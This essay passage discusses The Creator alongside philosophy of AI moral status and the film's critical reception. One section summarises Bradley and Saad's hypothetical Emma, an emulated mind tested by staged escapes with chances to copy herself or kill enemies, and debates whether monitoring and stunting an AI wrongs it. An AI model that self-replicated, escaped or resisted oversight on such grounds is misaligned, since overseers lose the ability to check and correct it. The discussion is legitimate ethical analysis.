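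A body may still matter indirectly for moral status. Ward (2025) argues in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a person needs agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness. He discusses a theory that animals came to have a concept of themselves by distinguishing the effects of their own movements from other changes in the world. If that is right, it might be harder for a system that never had a body to develop Alphie's capacities, but if it did develop them, its lack of a face would be no reason to discount them.

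The data-centre system also raises a problem that Alphie does not, because it could run as a thousand copies. Ward asks whether copies of a model would be separate persons or the same one, and what would happen if one copy received a little extra training. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that splits into a thousand on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday, and asks how many votes it should get. If the operators deleted 999 copies and kept one, they might have killed 999 persons or none. The film never has to deal with this because each simulant has its own mind and dies individually, though simulants often share faces.

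### What if nobody knows?

Both sides in the film are certain about the AIs' moral status, whereas Schwitzgebel writes mainly about what to do without that certainty. He says an AI has debatable personhood if it is reasonable to think that it might be a person and also reasonable to think that it falls far short of one. He expects such AIs because theories of consciousness disagree widely, and engineers may build very sophisticated machines long before anyone resolves the disagreement. According to some theories, even fundamental particles are conscious, while according to others, it is doubtful that dogs and apes are.

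Society would then face what he calls the full rights dilemma. If people deny these systems full rights and the systems turn out to be persons, people may enslave and kill them in enormous numbers. But if people grant full rights to systems that feel nothing, they will sacrifice real human interests for machines. For example, if a fire trapped six robots in one room and five humans in another, and a rescuer could reach only one room, full equality would mean saving the robots.

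A compromise would be to weigh each robot by the probability that it is a person. At a probability of 15%, six robots count as 0.9 of a person, so the rescuer saves the five humans. The rescuer saves the robots only if there are at least 34, which count as 5.1. Schwitzgebel finds this unsatisfactory because if the robots are persons, society has made them second-class citizens, and if they are not, a rescuer who chooses them lets five people die to save appliances.

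Even so, the dilemma offers a better argument against the war than the argument from likeness, because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the AIs feel. If an American officer who is 85% sure that simulants are just programming bombs a settlement of 200 of them, the expected number of persons killed is still 30. That he is probably right is a poor excuse for taking the risk. Schwitzgebel compares deleting a possible person for convenience to rolling a die when somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on one.

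The other side of the dilemma is just as serious. People normally want to be able to turn off a dangerous machine, but doing so becomes killing once the machine has full rights. Edwards makes the dilemma easier for his audience by suggesting that the AIs were innocent of the explosion. Outside the film, some people would refuse AIs such rights on principle. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV warned on 30 October 2026 against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, arguing that machines are instruments, not persons.

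Schwitzgebel proposes that we avoid building AIs whose moral status would be unclear. He admits that this could block valuable technology and that companies and governments would probably not all agree to it. In *The Creator*, it is decades too late for that, and people must choose between living with the AIs and destroying them.

### Making an AI safe without wronging it

The same uncertainty affects attempts to make AI safe. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning an AI, or giving it goals that fit human values, could easily wrong it if it has moral status. They don't discuss the film either, but their main example, Emma, is closer to a simulant than to a chatbot. Emma is an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers.

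The company tests whether Emma is safe by deceiving her into thinking she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. Bradley and Saad list ten ways such a process could wrong her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

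Bradley and Saad consider two defences. The company could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm, but it would still have wronged her, just as a thief wrongs his victim even if he has done her favours. It could also say that an unsafe Emma would be worse for everyone. Bradley and Saad take that danger seriously but point out that people have often justified atrocities against outsiders by citing the benefit to their own group. They think the company would have to justify the process even if there were only a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's, because the process involves many copies and many lifetimes of experience. They do not conclude that ethical alignment is impossible, but they would delay building such systems until someone has dealt with these problems.

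A cautious engineer would want to monitor Alphie's thoughts, stage false emergencies to see how she reacts, and slow the growth of her abilities. If she is a person, those precautions could amount to surveilling, deceiving and stunting her, but without them nobody can be sure that she is safe. No one in the film faces this choice, because the Americans want to destroy her and her own side reveres her.

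If Alphie has the moral status that Edwards wants viewers to see in her, the people fighting for the freedom of AIs may have wronged her by using her as a means to win. Bradley and Saad argue that creating a being can be wrong when its makers want it for its usefulness and do not plan to love it or promote its happiness for its own sake. Maya built Alphie, a copy of her own child, as a weapon. Garbarino, a critic for WORLD Radio, sees the suggestion of a loving intention but finds "nothing loving about turning a child into a weapon." Harun also treated her as a weapon in his plan for NOMAD.

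## How was the film received at a time of rising fear of AI?

*The Creator* opened on 29 September 2023, two days after the Writers Guild of America ended a long strike and while the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was still on strike. AI was an issue in both disputes. According to Reason's review of the film, screenwriters feared that producers would use programs such as ChatGPT to write scripts or rework union members' material, and they won some restrictions. According to TechSpot, actors feared that studios could scan their bodies and clone their voices.

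The actors' strike also kept the cast from promoting the film, so Edwards did it without them. He told the Los Angeles Times that he felt "like a groom in an empty church at my own wedding".

### The studio's question and the audience's answer

Edwards told Graham the timing was "a total fluke". Readers of the early drafts had wondered why anyone would ban something as useful as AI, and the studio made that one of its main notes. By 2023, he told the Los Angeles Times, everyone came into the cinema with the "default setting" that AI was "not good for society". According to GeekWire, he joked at a preview that the trick was to release a film about AI just before the robot apocalypse, which he expected in November or perhaps December.

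This change of mood caused a problem for the script, because Edwards and Weitz had written the opening for people who liked AI. Viewers in 2023 already feared AI and needed a reason to stop. The film gives them likeable robots and Harun's unproven remark about a coding error. Edwards said he was no more frightened of AI than before, but that writing the film in 2023 would have been "quite a different situation".

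### Ticket sales and scores

Forecasters expected the film to take $16 million to $19 million in its first weekend in the United States and Canada. It took $14.1 million and came third. It made $104.3 million worldwide, including $63.5 million from outside those two countries. Its production budget was $80 million. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket money and the budget leaves out advertising, so the film probably didn't earn back its costs in cinemas.

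Reviews were mostly favourable. On Rotten Tomatoes, 67% of about 324 critics' reviews are positive, and the audience score is 75%. Critics' scores average 63 out of 100 on Metacritic. Cinemagoers polled by CinemaScore gave the film a B+. Critics often praised its visuals and criticised its script. The Academy nominated it for Oscars for visual effects and sound.

None of these figures shows whether fear of AI kept people away, because several other factors affected takings on the same weekend. Before the release, Cindy White of The A.V. Club attributed the low forecasts partly to the public argument over generative AI, but also to an original story, a cast with few household names and weak promotion. Ben Sherlock of Screen Rant thought the argument over AI helped the film, and blamed its review score and ticket prices instead.

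### A welcome change or propaganda?

Critics who welcomed the message mostly did so because films had portrayed AI as a threat for so long. Reason, a libertarian magazine, traces Hollywood's killer AIs back to Frankenstein's monster and enjoys the irony that the first big film to open after the writers' strike was on the side of the machines. It also likes the portrayal of America as an overbearing empire, but it calls the film's big ideas simplistic and finds little in its politics beyond a loose approval of freedom, a belief that conscious machines matter morally and a distrust of American wars. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes the film as *The Terminator* with the robots given "the right of reply".

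Geeks of Color compares the film with the many earlier American science fiction films in which soldiers are the heroes and scientists are fools or worse. In *Terminator 2*, for instance, Sarah Connor goes after the well-meaning inventor of Skynet with a gun. The reviewer prefers a story in which a soldier slowly learns that his war rests on questionable information, as the wars in Vietnam and Iraq did.

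Travers (2023), in *'The Creator' is a visual miracle, shot with a poet's eye*, is more divided. He calls AI the film's "surprise hero" and likes the boldness of preferring it to human cruelty, but he thinks Edwards buries this provocation under sentimental platitudes. He also mistakenly suggests that the film's low cost makes a case for AI. The low cost is instead an argument for filming on location, since Edwards saved money by taking a small crew and light cameras to real places and adding visual effects afterwards.

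The harshest review came from the site We Are Movie Geeks, which gave the film one and a half stars out of four and called it "coldly manipulative". The reviewer watched an audience cheer at the end and thought they did not realise they were cheering the defeat of humankind. The reviewer argues that Edwards uses the oldest devices of heroic myth, along with a child to protect, to make AI look harmless while industry leaders were warning that it threatened human existence. The reviewer also asks who paid for the film and what they wanted from it.

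Little evidence supports the idea of a plan. Edwards began writing in 2018, well before the public alarm about AI. The studio's note does show that people there liked AI, but they were asking for a better reason to ban it, which strengthened the case against the machines. The review is also wrong that the film's androids obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human. The android Harun kills Howell with a grenade.

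The reviewer has a better point about the word "AI". The characters usually call the robots "AI" rather than "robots" or "androids", and viewers in 2023 were reading the same term every day in news about chatbots and job losses. The shared name could mislead people even if nobody intended it, because a viewer who comes to trust "AI" in the film has learned nothing about real software called AI.

TheWrap's review makes a similar objection more gently. It says the film makes sense as an allegory of acceptance, but that AI is a poor choice for the outcast because people's fears of it are "legitimate, urgent and shared globally". *The Creator Is a Shockingly Good Sci-Fi Riff on Vietnam War Movies* disagrees. It concedes that casting AI as a downtrodden minority is "certainly a choice" while people are fighting to stop companies from replacing them, but argues that the AI framing is "just bait"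 for a film about American violence.

The two reviews disagree about whether a viewer can forget what "AI" means. Forgetting was easier when Edwards began writing the film. By 2023, "AI" also meant a product that the viewer's employer might be buying, and someone who had just lost work to it could reasonably resent being asked to see it as a victim.

Sammie Purcell, Rough Draft Atlanta's critic, openly shared this resentment. She disliked how comfortable, even hopeful, the film seemed about AI replacing humanity, though she admitted this might be "my paranoia talking". The film's characters who donate their likeness to robots reminded her of actors' fear that studios would scan background performers and reuse their images.

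The resemblance is real, but the film leaves out what the actors were fighting about. Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that the unions were not trying to ban AI and wanted "consent and compensation", which he called a fair request. The donors in the film seem to have consented, but Edwards never shows whether anyone paid them or what they could do if they disliked how a simulant used their face.

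### Marks from an AI researcher

GeekWire asked a small panel to give the film separate scores out of ten for its relevance to the AI of 2023 and for entertainment.

| Panellist | Relevance to real AI | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Ranjay Krishna, AI researcher | 1 | 7 |
| Cathy Yuan, designer and researcher | 1 | 5 |
| Kurt Schlosser, GeekWire correspondent | 2 or 3 | 7 to 8 |
| The article's writer | 5 | 7 |

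Krishna said his score of 1 reflected the gap between the film's AI and real AI, where it is heading and the problems researchers think about. He was also puzzled to see old cathode ray monitors beside advanced displays, though the film's alternate past may explain them. Yuan thought the AIs should have communicated without speaking, a complaint Watts also makes in his essay. Yuan and Krishna are married and have co-written a paper on language models, so their low scores are not quite independent.

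Schlosser criticized the machines as too clumsy to fear and compared some of the robots to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent comedy. The writer's score of 5 was for the film's power to start a discussion.

A low mark for realism does not refute the film's moral argument, because a story about machines that are persons need not resemble today's AI, which may not be a person. But if Krishna is right, viewers can learn little about the chatbots they already use from the simulants' kindness or the danger of Alphie's power.

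### The charge of techno-Orientalism

Krishna also complained of the film's "lack of respect for other cultures", and several critics spent more time on this than on AI. Chang, in *Did AI Write This Film?*, calls the film the latest troubling example of techno-Orientalism, the habit of picturing Asia and Asians as futuristic, machine-like or less than fully human. He objects that Edwards equates Asians with advanced technology as if by reflex.

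Others object to how spiritual the film's Asians are. KPBS says they stand for wisdom and tradition, a positive stereotype that still restricts people. Film Freak Central's *The Creator (2023)* argues that such "totemic admiration" does more damage than hatred, and also criticizes the number of dead Asians on screen. The Reader (2023) quotes John Lui of The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, who found the romance dated in a film that makes the Asians "noble underdogs".

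These critics seem to disagree about whether the film's Asia is too modern or too traditional. Edwards fills its temples with robot monks, who are both modern and traditional.

The BFI's review, *The Creator: A striking sci-fi diminished by tired Hollywood tropes*, focuses more on how little agency the people of New Asia have. It grants that Edwards tries to show New Asia as an alternative to American violence, but finds that its people serve as "collateral damage" in an American spectacle. The plot largely supports this criticism. Maya designed New Asia's AIs and should be among the most important people in the war, but she spends most of the film in a coma. Taylor, an American, ends her life and plants the explosives on NOMAD. Alphie is the main exception, though she needs Taylor's help to reach NOMAD.

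The film's defenders can reply that Edwards has reversed an older picture of Asia. In *Blade Runner*, Asian signs and crowded food stalls help show how far Los Angeles has decayed. In *The Creator*, Los Angeles is a ruin because of what happened there, and Asia is where people have learned to live with their machines. The West has far more to be ashamed of in the film than the East. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Edwards presents Asia as a threat, but it doesn't help much with the BFI's complaint, since he could admire Asia and still use it as scenery.

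Edwards says the AIs are really people, which is his best defence against the charge of propaganda. If they are, the film is not an advertisement for software. But this defence makes the charge of techno-Orientalism harder to answer, because the AIs most resemble the Vietnamese villagers of earlier war films, and Edwards chose to represent them as machines. Although he did so to expose soldiers who fail to see them as human, a viewer who dislikes techno-Orientalism may still wonder why Asian victims had to become robots before an audience could be asked to pity them.

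### What Edwards thinks of real AI

In 2023 Edwards was optimistic about real AI, with reservations. He told the Los Angeles Times that people had feared electricity, computers and the internet too, and that nobody would now want to go back. He had visited leading AI figures at technology companies and found them reasonably optimistic but never entirely sure. He compared the situation to Russian roulette in which five bullets win you the lottery and one kills you. Even in a loose comparison, a one-in-six chance of death is an alarming risk for an optimist to suggest. He added that the companies would probably gamble anyway.

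Gareth Edwards, the film's director, pasted its first sequence into ChatGPT and asked what would happen next. One of the four possibilities it gave was "spot-on", and he could not decide whether ChatGPT was brilliant or he was a terrible writer. He also had an AI music company imitate the composer Hans Zimmer and rated the result about 7 out of 10. Because people go to Zimmer for a 10, Edwards then hired him.

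Edwards mainly hoped AI would make films cheap enough for directors to take risks. He compared it to the electric guitar, which let teenagers form bands in their garages. He reasoned that if the films were rubbish, they would threaten nobody, and if they were wonderful, everyone would want to see them. This leaves out the possibility that the films are good enough to sell and put many people out of work. Edwards was aware of the problem. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry site, reports that he wondered where cheap AI film-making would leave craft skills.

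By May 2026 Edwards was recommending generative AI to other film-makers. At AI on the Lot, an Amazon event in Los Angeles, he said that it "might be up there with the camera" as a tool and would be better than computer-generated imagery. Gizmodo's *'Star Wars' and 'Jurassic World' Director Gareth Edwards Is All for AI*, drawing on The Hollywood Reporter, also quotes him as saying that AI has "no taste whatsoever". He compared working with it to having a second-unit director "who is a billionaire on acid" and will try anything but may ignore your notes. He thought it was good only for trying out versions and discovering what a film should be, after which the director should go and make it.

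Gizmodo takes this to mean that Edwards would keep AI out of the finished film. But BANG Premier's *Gareth Edwards 'excited' about AI's impact on movies* reports that he wants to make a hybrid film with generative AI and has held off because the tools change every three months. Perhaps he means to follow his own rule until the tools change less often. Gizmodo was unimpressed either way and asked whether the AI's ideas came from other people's films, perhaps including *The Creator*. TechSpot notes that most of Hollywood does not share his enthusiasm.

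Edwards can consistently believe that today's AI is a tool and that a future AI might be a person. His film is about the wrong of treating AIs as servants, but those AIs can suffer, whereas he talks about generative AI as he would about a camera. So he is not necessarily a hypocrite for now praising an AI that does what he asks.

He has no way to tell when one has become the other. In 2023 he said he was "100% sure" that people would treat such beings as equals when they appeared. His own film is a reason to doubt this. The Americans in it also began with useful machines, and they kept calling them programming even after the machines changed. A film-maker who saves millions by relying on an AI every day would have a strong reason to make the same mistake.

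### Did the film change anyone's mind?

Both sides in the propaganda dispute assume films like this one affect what people believe. We Are Movie Geeks warns that the false link between harmless robots and AI will sink into the subconscious. Edwards told the Los Angeles Times that most of the world's problems come from groups failing to see each other's point of view, which suggests he hoped showing the AIs' side would do some good.

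Nobody appears to have measured the film's effect on attitudes to AI. The cheering audience is weak evidence, since people also cheer for bank robbers in films without becoming more tolerant of real ones. The B+ from CinemaScore shows only that viewers enjoyed the film. Kate Darling's experiment with robotic dinosaurs is more relevant, but her volunteers had handled the machines themselves, and their reluctance to break one is little indication of what they would have thought of a law on AI a month later.

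A proper test would randomly assign people to watch *The Creator* or an unrelated film, and question them before, straight after and some weeks later. The film could make someone more willing to believe that a machine might suffer, but no more willing to trust the companies that build machines or to let an AI control weapons. The test would need separate questions to detect that difference, which a single question about whether AI is good or bad would hide. It would also help to show a third group *The Terminator*, to find out whether a friendly robot changes people's views as much as a hostile one.

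Even if the film strongly affected each viewer, it reached a limited audience at first. It earned $40.8 million in the United States and Canada, or about four million admissions at around $10 a ticket, from a combined population of more than 370 million. The opening audience was 71% male, and about half was between 18 and 34. Many more people could see the film once it reached Disney+ and Hulu in December 2023, but by then they were also hearing about AI from the news, their employers and chatbots.
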